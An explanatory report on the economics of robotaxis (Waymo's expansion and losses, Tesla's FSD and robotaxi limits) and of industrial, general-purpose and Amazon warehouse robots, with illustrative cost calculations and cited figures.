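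If driver assistance eventually leads GM and Ford to driverless private cars, those cars will arrive later than the companies once promised but could then spread faster. A robotaxi company has to buy every car it adds, whereas GM's customers pay for theirs, and GM already sells hundreds of thousands of vehicles a year with much of the necessary equipment. A system that became reliable enough in 2030 could reach more cars in its first year than a robotaxi company could afford to buy in several. The slower route might therefore delay widespread use much less than it delays the first driverless trip in a GM car.

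If the carmakers have left the work to others, the pace depends on those companies. A supplier to ten carmakers can spread its costs over all their cars, as the developer of a general model can over its customers, so progress could be as fast as before, or faster. But with fewer developers, the field would suffer more if one failed, and the survivors would face less competition. Carmakers would also have less say over the price. Other companies' work already influenced GM's decision to drop robotaxis in 2024, since Waymo and other rivals had made the market more crowded as Cruise was falling behind.

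## Waymo and Tesla: driverless service in limited areas

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the largest of the American robotaxi companies that GM decided not to compete with. It began driverless service in one small area and has kept expanding. Tesla promised customers a car that would drive itself anywhere, but its cars now drive without supervision only in small zones of a few cities. Both companies are still pursuing wider driverless service, although Waymo could have settled for the cities it already serves and Tesla for a driver-assistance product with 1.74 million subscriptions.

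### How far Waymo has spread

Waymo's first driverless service for the general public covered about 50 square miles of suburban Phoenix in 2020. By February 2026, the company was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). It opened in its 15th US city in September and plans to enter Singapore (Browning, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*, 2026). It also plans to enter London and Tokyo.

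Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passes on Bloomberg's estimates from the start of September, which include these:

| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 330 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | More than 350 |
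| Austin | More than 300 | More than 150 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 100 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Houston | More than 50 | 50 |

The service areas in Dallas and Houston are about as large as the Phoenix area was in 2020, and Phoenix has since grown to seven times that size. Waymo is still expanding its older areas while opening new ones. Within a week in late October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five cities (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), roughly a sixth of the total in Bloomberg's estimates. A large area doesn't necessarily mean a large service, though, since Waymo has about five times as many cars per square mile in Los Angeles as in Phoenix.

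The best recent figures on rides come from California's utilities regulator and cover only that state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. Somewhat more than half of Waymo's cars are in California. If each car elsewhere gave only half as many rides as a car in California, the national total would be a little over 500,000 a week.

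Growth in California has slowed. Weekly rides in September were only about 8% above April's, and the third quarter had 3% fewer rides than the second. One likely cause is that Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months, resuming at the end of July. The pause shows that a company can shrink its operational design domain even after years of service.

### What it takes to open a city

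Before Waymo carries passengers in a new city, it sends out cars with human drivers to make a detailed three-dimensional map of lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights. The cars then drive themselves with a specialist at the wheel, and later with nobody at the wheel and only employees as passengers. Meanwhile, the company obtains any permits the state requires, shows police and firefighters how to deal with a driverless car, and finds depots where staff can charge, clean and repair the fleet.

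Opening to the public also takes time. California approved service in San Diego in August 2026 (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). At the start of September, Waymo began admitting people from a waiting list in San Diego, Denver and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It opened service in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio to everyone on October 14, and added San Antonio's airport, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

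Some of this work gets cheaper with each city. Waymo pays for its driving software only once, and the software's ability to handle cyclists in Phoenix carries over to Nashville, so testers can concentrate on what is unusual about the new city. One permit may cover many towns, as California's approval did in August when it extended to 18 counties. Mapping gets cheaper more slowly because someone has to drive down every street at least once, and depots hardly get cheaper at all.

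Suppose, with invented figures, that mapping and testing cost $200 million for the first city, and that this cost falls by 30% each time the number of cities doubles. Depots and permits cost $30 million per city, regardless of the number of cities. Each city starts with 300 cars. As in the earlier example, each car earns $30,000 a year above its running costs, so the cars in one city earn $9 million a year.

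| City | Mapping and testing | Total cost of opening | Years to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $200 million | $230 million | 26 |
| 2nd | $140 million | $170 million | 19 |
| 4th | $98 million | $128 million | 14 |
| 8th | $69 million | $99 million | 11 |
| 16th | $48 million | $78 million | 9 |

The 16th city costs a third as much to open as the first, but it still takes nine years to pay for itself. If demand there grew to 1,000 cars, the company would recover its money in less than three years, not counting the cost of extra depot space. So adding cars to an existing city can be a better investment than opening a new one. A town that needs only 30 cars would bring in $0.9 million a year, so the company would skip it unless a nearby depot could serve it. Even a company with excellent software might therefore leave much of the country without robotaxis.

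In the fixed-cost rule, F is the cost of the general system, here the driving software, and g is the cost of adapting it, here to a new city. Waymo has already spent most of F, so it has good reason to continue as long as the next city will earn back its g. That cost could rise again in Denver, which has snow, and in London, Tokyo and Singapore, where cars drive on the left.

Waymo took more than five years to reach six metropolitan areas, then about eight months to open nine more cities. The faster pace could mean that each new city costs less to open, but Waymo also had much more money to spend in those eight months, so the pace alone doesn't show this.

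### Empty miles and remote help

A taxi earns money only with a passenger aboard. In California, Waymo's cars were empty for 47.9% of the miles they drove in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. They drove 1.92 miles in total for every mile with a passenger, up from 1.70. If the cost of driving a mile stayed the same, each paid mile cost 13% more. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so a car drove more than eight miles to provide it.

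Hubbard suggests the cause may be that Waymo added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or distributed its fleet badly while freeway service was only partly back. The first would be a bad sign for profits, because more cars wouldn't bring proportionately more rides. The second would be less worrying, since the empty miles would be part of the cost of expansion. Before this year's increase, the share of miles with a passenger had risen from 45% to about 58% as the service matured, so the problem may well be temporary.

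Waymo's cars also need human help fairly often. Remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times during the quarter, or about once every 206 miles. They don't drive the cars themselves, so the service can still count as level 4. The cost of employing them looks modest. If each case took five minutes, the total would be about 13,500 hours, the work of 27 full-time employees. Waymo would need more staff than that to cover nights and busy periods, but still far fewer than if every car had a driver.

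### Does Waymo pay?

Waymo doesn't publish its own profits. Alphabet reports its results together with those of several smaller businesses, in a division called Other Bets. In the third quarter of 2026, Other Bets had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. The division also sells internet service, so these figures are a poor guide to Waymo's revenue. Other Bets' revenue grew by only 8% in a year in which Waymo's quarterly rides in California grew by 53%, so either fares fell sharply or the other businesses shrank.

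Waymo itself was "EBITDA-negative" when it was looking for a loan, a source told the financial-news service Octus. EBITDA is a company's earnings before it subtracts interest, taxes and the declining value of its equipment, so Waymo was evidently losing money even before counting the wear on its cars. Together with the size of the division's loss, this makes it nearly certain that Waymo has no operating profit. Negative EBITDA doesn't show whether each car brings in more than it costs to run, because EBITDA also subtracts the cost of engineers.

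A larger fleet alone probably won't close the gap soon. If Waymo accounted for the whole loss of $8.2 billion a year, it would need about 273,000 more cars to cover it if each contributed $30,000 a year, or 82,000 if each contributed a generous $100,000. Some of the loss must come from other businesses, and some from opening new cities, which Waymo could stop doing. But to close the gap, Waymo would still have to grow far beyond its present size, spend much less on development and expansion, or both.

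In February 2026 Waymo sold $16 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $126 billion. The round exceeded what GM spent on Cruise in eight years. Waymo said it would use the money to expand its fleet and staff and enter more cities in the United States and abroad, and it was preparing for more than 20 of them in 2026. Alphabet was to supply $13 billion of the total, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026), so outside investors may have contributed only about $3 billion.

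In October Waymo also borrowed $5 billion, its first loan. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo again gave expansion as the purpose and plans to use part of the money to increase its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo拟利用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队规模扩至原来5倍* (第一财经, 2026) gives an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. At the $100,000 per car assumed earlier, 16,000 more cars would cost $1.6 billion, less than Other Bets loses in a quarter.

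Waymo's lenders charged 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate, a premium that costs the company about $260 million a year (Dina, 2026, *'Complement our equity financing with debt'*). Lenders normally charge this much only when they see a real risk of not being repaid, so they appear less certain about Waymo's future than its valuation suggests.

Waymo's record shows that a company will expand a narrow service at a heavy loss when it expects large profits later. It doesn't yet show what a company does once narrow autonomy is profitable, because the service still loses money. Waymo might use its first profits to enter harder places, or it might stop at the richest 50 cities and return the money to shareholders.

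### Tesla's attempt to drive anywhere

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They compare what these sensors detect with a stored map. Tesla relies on cameras. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software uses neural networks trained on video from customers' cars to turn camera images into steering and braking. It doesn't need a detailed map of each street, so in principle one version can drive in any city.

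Each company's choice of sensors fits its business. If lidar and other extra equipment cost $10,000 per car, a robotaxi that earns $30,000 a year would earn that back in four months. Tesla delivered about 1.74 million cars in the year to September 2026, and the same equipment would have added about $17 billion to their cost, although many buyers would never have used it.

If a car uses only cameras, no other kind of sensor can catch their mistakes. Suppose cameras overlook one pedestrian in 10,000 and lidar overlooks one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both will overlook only one in 10 million, and cameras alone would have to become a thousand times better to match that. The failures aren't fully independent, because heavy rain can interfere with both, so the advantage of a second sensor is smaller. Better software may also make up for some of the difference.

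Tesla's stated aim has been much broader than Waymo's. On an earnings call transcribed by AlphaStreet, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that millions of existing cars would become fully self-driving "with a software update". On a 2026 call transcribed by Equibles, the company said it expected unsupervised driving to become available wherever it was legal worldwide.

Older cars needed more than a simple update. They have a less powerful computer and different cameras, so Tesla trained a reduced version of its software to imitate the newer one, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). This is another use of distillation. The document also states that a driver must still supervise the system and that it doesn't make the car autonomous.

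### Income from supervised driving

FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026). The count includes people who paid once for the software as well as those who pay monthly, a definition Tesla took from Musk's 2025 pay award. In North America, more than 75% of new Teslas came with a subscription, according to 苏's *特斯拉加速切割"旧故事"，马斯克回应"FSD入华* (2026), up from about 55% a quarter earlier.

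Tesla doesn't publish FSD revenue separately. At an illustrative $100 a month, 1.74 million subscribers would pay about $2.1 billion a year, though the real figure should be lower to the extent that customers paid once, years ago, instead of monthly. The software seems to bring in more than it costs to provide. Tesla's gross margin on cars, excluding the regulatory credits it sells to other carmakers, rose from 15.4% to 18.1% in a year, and Tesla cited growth in FSD subscriptions as one reason.

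Tesla has therefore earned money from a limited product for years, as GM has with Super Cruise, but on a larger scale, and it hasn't settled for that product. Its research and development spending rose by 69% to $2.76 billion in the third quarter, while operating profit fell by 56% to $718 million. With the previous year's research budget, Tesla would have made about $1.85 billion, more than it did a year earlier. The additional money went to several projects, including robots and chips, so the increase doesn't show how much more Tesla spent on driving. Still, Tesla gave up more than half of its possible profit to work on things it can't yet sell at scale.

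Tesla also had an unusual reason to keep working on driverless cars. Musk has been promising FSD buyers a driverless car since 2016, and some of them presumably paid for the future product as much as for the current one. Giving up would make FSD less attractive and could lead to refund claims. This reverses the replacement effect, because Tesla's existing profit depends partly on customers believing that the better product is coming. GM has sold Super Cruise mainly for what it already does, so it is freer to give up on driverless cars.

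Tesla's robotaxi business may still come into conflict with its car sales. In its second-quarter update, Tesla warned that deliveries would depend partly on how it divides cars between customers and its own fleet. In November it began taking orders at $29,990 for the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel. If each one could earn Tesla $30,000 a year above its running costs, Tesla would have little reason to sell any. Its willingness to sell suggests it expects to earn less than that, or can't yet use all of them in its own fleet.

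### The limits on Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service was live in seven metropolitan areas by July 2026. Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa have unsupervised cars, while in the San Francisco Bay Area a human still supervises every car. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that most of the service zones are small, and that the cars keep to low-speed routes and largely avoid highways.

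These limits can make a trip much longer. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a passenger who spent 70 minutes on a journey that normally takes about 10 minutes by highway. Other riders thought the car was also avoiding level railroad crossings and had to go far south to reach a bridge. This is one passenger's story, but a general rule of the service caused the detour.

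In October Tesla extended its Houston robotaxi zone in a long corridor to downtown. It had 34 cars to serve the whole zone, according to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Ethan McKanna, a former Tesla employee who runs a robotaxi-tracking website, couldn't book a pickup at some places well inside the published zone. One quoted trip would have taken 40 minutes to go two blocks. McKanna says other companies' maps also include streets they don't serve, but he considers Houston the worst case he has seen. Service-area maps are therefore a doubtful measure of progress for any robotaxi company, including Waymo.

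Tesla's supervised software drives on highways every day, so the restriction probably doesn't mean its cars can't do so. FSD has more than 100,000 users in nine European Union countries, but they all have to watch the road. As with GM's eyes-off system, driving without human supervision requires much better evidence of safety, especially at highway speed.

Tesla's safety evidence is still thin. At its shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026, the company said its fleet had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, and Musk said he knew of no injuries, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). By the statistical rule of three, 10 million miles without an injury would show with 95% confidence only that injuries happen less than once every 3.3 million miles. Waymo had driven 127 million autonomous miles by February and reported 90% fewer serious-injury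 crashes than human drivers. It drove another 33 million miles in California alone in the third quarter.

Tesla has also narrowed its goal of unsupervised driving in customers' own cars. On its October earnings call, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the starting date. He described owners adding their cars to Tesla's managed taxi fleet, so the cars would drive unsupervised only inside its robotaxi zones. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, reports the same date and notes that Tesla hasn't explained what owners would earn or who would insure them. At the December meeting, Musk again described a network that owners could join and leave, but gave no starting date.

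Even under this limited plan, Tesla could quickly gain more than 17,000 robotaxis without buying them if 1% of FSD subscribers took part. That is close to Waymo's goal for the end of 2027. But relatively few subscribers live in the zones or own a suitable car. Tesla's staff also have to move stuck Cybercabs remotely, because the software that would let owners do it isn't finished.

Tesla prepares for new cities much as Waymo does. Its update lists testing, permits and training for first responders, and a taxi fleet needs places to charge and clean its cars whatever sensors they use. A system designed to drive anywhere may save most of the cost of mapping, but adding a city still costs money. Tesla opened in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in a single month, which may mean that its costs are low, or only that a small zone with a few cars requires little work.

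### General driving or general AI?

Both companies are getting better at general driving. Waymo uses one driving system in 15 cities, and a version of the software that Tesla sells to drivers also runs its robotaxis, as InsideEVs reports. But the cars still only drive, so this progress brings AGI closer only if the methods, data or money help with other kinds of work.

Waymo uses Alphabet's general models. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental system built by training Gemini, Google's general model, on driving. EMMA was better at planning the car's path, detecting objects and recognizing the layout of the road when it was trained on all three tasks together. But it could use only a few camera images at a time, did not use lidar and needed a lot of computing power. Waymo has since said that it used Gemini to train part of the large model behind its driving software, so that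 the cars would better understand rare situations. In February 2026 it introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes. The simulator lets Waymo practice for events that its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado.

In all of these projects, driving benefits from general AI. There is much less public evidence that driving projects improve general AI, such as a version of Gemini that got better at unrelated tasks because of Waymo's data. Driving videos could teach a model about how objects and people move, but so could the enormous amount of other video Google already has. General models may still be the cheapest way for Waymo to handle unfamiliar cities, since a system that can already interpret parades and roadworks needs less local preparation. If so, even a company that only wants to sell taxi rides has a reason to pay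 for progress in general models.

Tesla has a more direct connection between driving and other work. It uses its Cortex 2 computing center in Texas to develop software for both its cars and its humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla's cars also come with Grok, a general chatbot from another of Musk's companies, which can make phone calls and play music. But Grok is a separate product, and improvements to the driving software don't make Grok more capable.

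The funding effect from robotaxis is negative for now, because Waymo takes money from Alphabet instead of supplying it. Alphabet funds its general AI research mainly from advertising and cloud computing, and it made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter. Waymo may divert money from that research, but any such diversion is small relative to Alphabet's budget. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in that quarter, mostly on AI infrastructure. Even if Waymo accounted for the entire loss at Other Bets, and Alphabet would otherwise have spent all that money on general AI, it would have added only about 4% to this investment.

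Computing power and skilled engineers may matter more than money. Waymo turned to borrowing partly because its AI costs were rising, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Its researchers and Tesla's driving engineers could probably find work on general models. But Tesla wasn't building a general language model before it started its driving program, so closing that program wouldn't automatically move its engineers or computers to AGI work.

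## Factory and warehouse robots: from single-task to general-purpose machines

Robotaxis still lose money, but industrial robots have paid for themselves for decades by repeating fixed tasks such as welding, painting and loading machines. Their makers mostly used the profits to improve the robots they already sold, rather than to develop ones that learn many jobs. AI companies and start-ups now lead the work on general-purpose robots.

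Sales of conventional industrial robots are still growing. Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. They installed more than 600,000 that year, up 11%, including 354,000 in China, almost 38,500 in the United States and about 36,200 in Japan. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

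Industrial robots are "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose" under the definition IFR (2026) uses, and the arm itself can do many jobs. Most of the limits that keep it to one job come from the equipment and software around it.

### What a robot cell costs

A robot cell consists of an arm and the equipment it needs for its task, including a gripper, fixtures that hold the parts in exactly the right place, a program, and guards that keep people safe. Zane Michael, a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, says in *Time and Money* that, as a rule of thumb, a small arm costs $20,000 to $25,000 and making it work in a factory costs another four to six times as much. *Industrial Robot Integration*, a supplier's guide, breaks down the cost of a typical cell with a more expensive arm. The last column below is only a rough guide, since reuse depends on how similar the next product is.

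| Part of the cell | Typical cost | Reusable for a different product? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and controller | $40,000–$90,000 | Yes |
| Gripper and other tooling | $12,000–$40,000 | Rarely |
| Fixtures | $10,000–$30,000 | Rarely |
| Guards and safety scanners | $8,000–$25,000 | Often |
| Controls, integration and programming | $35,000–$80,000 | In part |
| Commissioning and training | $6,000–$15,000 | In part |

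These costs total $111,000 to $280,000, and the arm accounts for about a third. Under Michael's rule, the arm is only a fifth to a seventh of the total, but the two estimates are closer in dollars. Everything except the arm costs $80,000 to $150,000 by his rule and $71,000 to $190,000 by the guide's figures.

Much of this spending does not carry over to the next product. For *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed managers and engineers at nine European robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes. A maker of power tools and appliances told them that companies often have to redesign whole robot cells around different grippers when new objects come onto a line. One of its camera systems had failed after small changes to the parts. Some manufacturers find it cheaper to scrap all their robots when they take a production line apart, although the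 arms could work elsewhere.

### When a reusable robot is cheaper

A dedicated cell with a $22,500 arm and $112,500 of integration, five times the price of the arm, costs $135,000. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robots learning tasks that involve physical contact, estimates that a robot that can learn a new job without a custom cell needs about $40,000 of hardware and $20,000 of setup. The hardware costs nearly twice as much as the dedicated arm, but the setup costs less than a fifth as much as the dedicated cell's integration. The setup figure assumes a minimal installation, so a real factory might well pay more.

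The running costs in this example are invented. Each robot costs $12 an hour to run. The dedicated cell makes 240 parts an hour, at 5 cents each, while the slower reusable robot makes 80, at 15 cents each. For n parts of a single product, the total costs are:

Dedicated cell: $135,000 + $0.05n

Reusable robot: $60,000 + $0.15n

The two are equal at 750,000 parts, and beyond that the dedicated cell is cheaper.

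| Production | Dedicated cell | Reusable robot |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 parts of one product | $140,000 | $75,000 |
| 750,000 parts of one product | $172,500 | $172,500 |
| 2 million parts of one product | $235,000 | $360,000 |
| 100,000 parts each of 20 products, one after another | $2.37 million | $740,000 |

The last two rows involve the same number of parts, and the factory keeps its arm in both, but with 20 products it has to pay for integration 20 times.

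A deadline makes the dedicated cell more attractive. The reusable robot makes 480,000 parts in a year of 6,000 working hours, so a factory that needs more than that within a year must buy a second one. The dedicated cell then becomes cheaper at about 480,000 parts a year instead of 750,000 parts in total. Mistakes by the reusable robot also favor the dedicated cell. If the robot fails on one part in ten and each failure takes 50 cents of a worker's time, each part costs another 5 cents on average, and the break-even point without a deadline falls to 500,000 parts.

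A factory may also be choosing between a robot and a person. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest batch worth producing:

Smallest batch = (C_fixed + C_switch) / (p − c)

C_fixed is the cost of equipment the factory needs for any product, C_switch is the cost of changing to a new product, p is the revenue from each part, and c is the cost of making one more. Suppose the factory already owns both robots, so C_fixed is zero, and each part replaces 55 cents of manual work. Repaying the cost of integration then takes a batch of 225,000 parts with the dedicated arm and 50,000 with the reusable robot.

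General-purpose robots should therefore find their first customers mainly among companies that can't use conventional robots profitably. Small and medium-sized companies often make many products in small numbers, and Sanneman and colleagues cite an estimate that such companies provide 60% to 70% of manufacturing jobs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A robot maker that served them would gain new customers while keeping most of its car-factory customers, so the replacement effect is unlikely to be the main reason robot makers stuck to narrow robots.

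### Why the established makers stayed narrow

All the organizations that Sanneman and colleagues interviewed wanted more flexible robots. There were two technical obstacles: robots couldn't recognize parts reliably when the lighting or the parts changed, and their grippers struggled with soft objects. As with the attempt to build a generic expert system in the 1980s, people wanted a general system before anyone knew how to build one.

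Existing customers also demanded reliability, which favors proven machines. A carmaker in the study expects a robot to run almost around the clock for at least seven years, or about 61,000 hours. The maker of power tools said that "every minute that a robot is not moving is money out the window". A start-up's robot can't have a seven-year record, however good it is. One robot manufacturer said that a new arm takes about seven years to develop, and recent improvements had mostly been in safety and sensors.

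Some commercial incentives discouraged flexibility. Robot arms had become so similar that manufacturers relied on their own software interfaces to stand out, and one manufacturer said suppliers didn't want common standards. Incompatible software makes it harder for customers to switch suppliers, and also harder to move a robot to another job. Two of the manufacturers also sold integration services, so they would have lost some business if their robots needed little integration. Nobody in the study gave this as a reason for keeping robots specialized, though people might not admit it to an interviewer.

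The interviews took place before today's general robot models existed, but *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of research on using such models in industry, still lists high cost and difficult integration among the obstacles. Established robot makers have responded differently. In October 2025 the Swiss company ABB agreed to sell its robotics business for about $5.4 billion to SoftBank, a Japanese investor that wants to combine robots with advanced AI. The Japanese manufacturer FANUC announced in December 2025 that it would work with the chip company Nvidia on AI for its robots. Such a partnership is much cheaper than developing a general model alone, and it doesn't show that FANUC is spending a large part of its own budget on such a model.

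Other companies are paying for most of the general models. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) cites recent ones from Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and from the start-ups Physical Intelligence, Skild and Generalist AI. Google and Nvidia already had expertise in general AI, and the start-ups have no older robot business to protect. These companies can also spread the cost of a model over many manufacturers' machines. Such a model is more an opportunity than a threat for arm makers, because easier setup should help them sell more arms. They have the same reason to wait that Ford had with driverless cars, and waiting is less risky for them.

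### How a robot foundation model learns

A robot foundation model usually starts as a model trained on images and text. Its developers then record people controlling robots. Each recording contains an instruction, such as "put the mug in the bin", along with the camera images and the robot's movements at every moment. During training, the model receives the instruction and images and predicts the next movements. The training program compares the prediction with the recorded movements and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. After training on many recordings, the model can control a robot itself. Researchers call this a vision-language-action model.

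A model trained on several tasks and robots can use one recording to learn more than one job. Reaching for a mug and reaching for a screwdriver have much in common, even for arms with different joints. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes several ways of sharing what a model learns. Octo is a trained model that developers can adapt to other sensors and kinds of movement. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 combines recordings from several robots with web data so that it can handle objects in unfamiliar homes. Nvidia's GR00T has one part that interprets images and language and another that generates movements.

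The web has plenty of pictures and text but almost no recordings of robot movements, which developers have to collect in real time. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) tested whether videos filmed from a person's point of view could make up for this shortage. The researchers trained one model on 14,618 hours of robot data, equivalent to 20 months of nonstop work by a single robot. They trained others on the same data plus human video, then tested all the models in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator on tasks they had not practiced.

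| Human video added | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 11.48% |
| 15,901 hours | 13.16% |
| 45,938 hours | 13.94% |

The video helped, but the best model still failed about six times in seven. It did much better on some tasks that the robot-only model could already do, such as clicking a bell, where it succeeded 86% of the time compared with the robot-only model's 66%. Increasing the video from 15,901 to 45,938 hours raised success by 1.44 percentage points in scenes with random variations and by only 0.12 points in plain ones. That fits the idea that varied experience mainly helps a robot cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

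When a general model often fails at a new task, developers often train it further on that task. *Rho* (2026) did this separately for each task in some of its tests, and gave each resulting model 30 trials without human help. A factory that used such a robot would have a narrow product built on investment in a general model. Under the fixed-cost rule, the extra training is part of the cost of adapting the system to each task.

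### Tests of general robot models

In October 2026, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reported a test of π0.5 on a real robot arm. There were four tasks: putting three pieces of fruit in a basket, placing the requested object in a clear bin, putting a marker in a mug and stacking three bowls. The original model succeeded in 67 of 100 trials. A restricted version succeeded in 64 and worked faster, but the difference in success could easily be due to chance. With only 100 trials, the original model's true success rate on these tasks could be anywhere from about 57% to 76%.

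A 67% success rate is impressive for one model doing such different things, but it is far too low for most factories. At that rate, a robot making 80 attempts an hour would fail about 26 times. If each failure cost 50 cents, the dedicated cell in the earlier example would become cheaper at about 280,000 parts.

*World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) used general language models to direct simulated robots in 50 tasks. The system started from a demonstration, practiced, and stored what it learned in a memory that the researchers froze before the final test. In eight of the tasks, the test used only objects different from the one in the demonstration, and success rates ranged from 75% to 100%. This is much better evidence of flexibility than success with familiar objects, although simulated objects are easier to handle than real ones.

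But the robots were very slow. A typical attempt took 3.6 minutes with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 6.4 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. About 80% of that time was spent waiting for the language model. Without the wait, the faster system would need about 43 seconds per attempt and could make 83 attempts an hour instead of 17. Faster models could therefore remove most of the delay without any improvement in the robot, so companies that build general language models may advance robotics without meaning to.

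A factory can learn little from a success rate alone about whether a robot would be worth its cost. PhAIL, a public leaderboard for robot models, therefore measures how many items each model moves in an hour, using hundreds of runs per model. All the models control the same arm and move items from one container to another, and the person running the test doesn't know which one is running.

### Amazon's warehouses

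Amazon designs its own robots and uses more than a million of them. According to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), Scott Dresser, Amazon's vice president for robotics, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that only a few thousand are arms that handle goods. Most of the others move things around. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, whose low robots slid under shelves and carried them to workers. This saved the workers a lot of walking without requiring a robot that could tell a book from a bottle of shampoo. Carrying things is still the easiest job to automate, including outside factories. IFR counts 117,000 transport and logistics robots among the almost 250,000 professional service robots sold worldwide in 2025.

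Taking items off the shelves and putting them back is much harder. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon robot that pushes products into fabric shelves already crowded with other products. One warehouse can hold more than a million different products, and new ones keep arriving, so the robot can't rely on a separate program for each. It can handle a far wider range of objects than a welding robot, but all it does with them is put them on shelves.

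Amazon used specialized machines for this work instead of one versatile pair of arms. One machine turns the item to face the right way, and another pulls aside the elastic bands across the shelf. A third pushes the stored products together with a thin metal plank, then feeds in the new one from between two small conveyor belts. The machines can work at the same time, and each is more reliable because its job is simple. One person checks and loads the incoming items for three such stations.

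In 100,000 attempts at a working warehouse, the robot had these results:

| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Stored the item correctly | 85.9% |
| Couldn't store it, but kept hold of it | 9.3% |
| Dropped an item | 3.8% |
| Damaged an item | 0.2% |
| Other problem, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |

Amazon's storage robot succeeded 91% of the time when there was already room for the item or the robot could stack it, but only 67% of the time when it had to push other items aside. In March 2025 the robots stored 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. In a separate test, a better method of choosing where to put each item made the robots about 7% faster, which would nearly close the gap. Amazon also wants each station to run for more than 20 hours a day. At 224 items an hour, a station running that long would store more than twice as much in a day as a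 person does in an eight-hour shift.

Errors are now a bigger problem than speed. At these rates, a station drops, damages, or badly places an item about every five minutes. Amazon's workers put items on shelves more than 14 billion times a year. If robots made that many attempts and damaged 0.24% of the items, they would damage about 34 million a year.

Even so, the robots have improved a great deal in ten years. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot in that contest for research teams handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could handle about 400 an hour on a harder version of the task. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the next year's winner reached about 100 an hour. These contests involved a few dozen products and somewhat different tasks,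 so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those from the warehouse.

Vulcan, Amazon's robot with a sense of touch, also picks items from shelves. In a trial in early 2025, it succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts to remove an item, but BTW Media points out that it completed only 4,690 of the 6,561 requests it received, or 71.5%. For many of the others, it couldn't find a workable plan and left the job to a person. Each handover takes a worker's time and may also send a shelf on an extra trip, adding to traffic in the warehouse.

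Amazon has kept adding narrow robots while paying for broader ones. It says one warehouse in Louisiana uses eight different robot systems. In June 2026 the company introduced a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, as part of a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses (BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026)). Huxiu reports that Amazon also expects to more than double its robot arms in 2026 and to use its Vulcan robot more widely in 2027. Its Sparrow arm already uses a foundation model to reduce the need for separate rules for each product.

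More ambitious machines have not always lasted. In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, which coordinated several robot arms. By February 2026 Amazon had stopped using it in its operations, though it planned to use the underlying technology elsewhere, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

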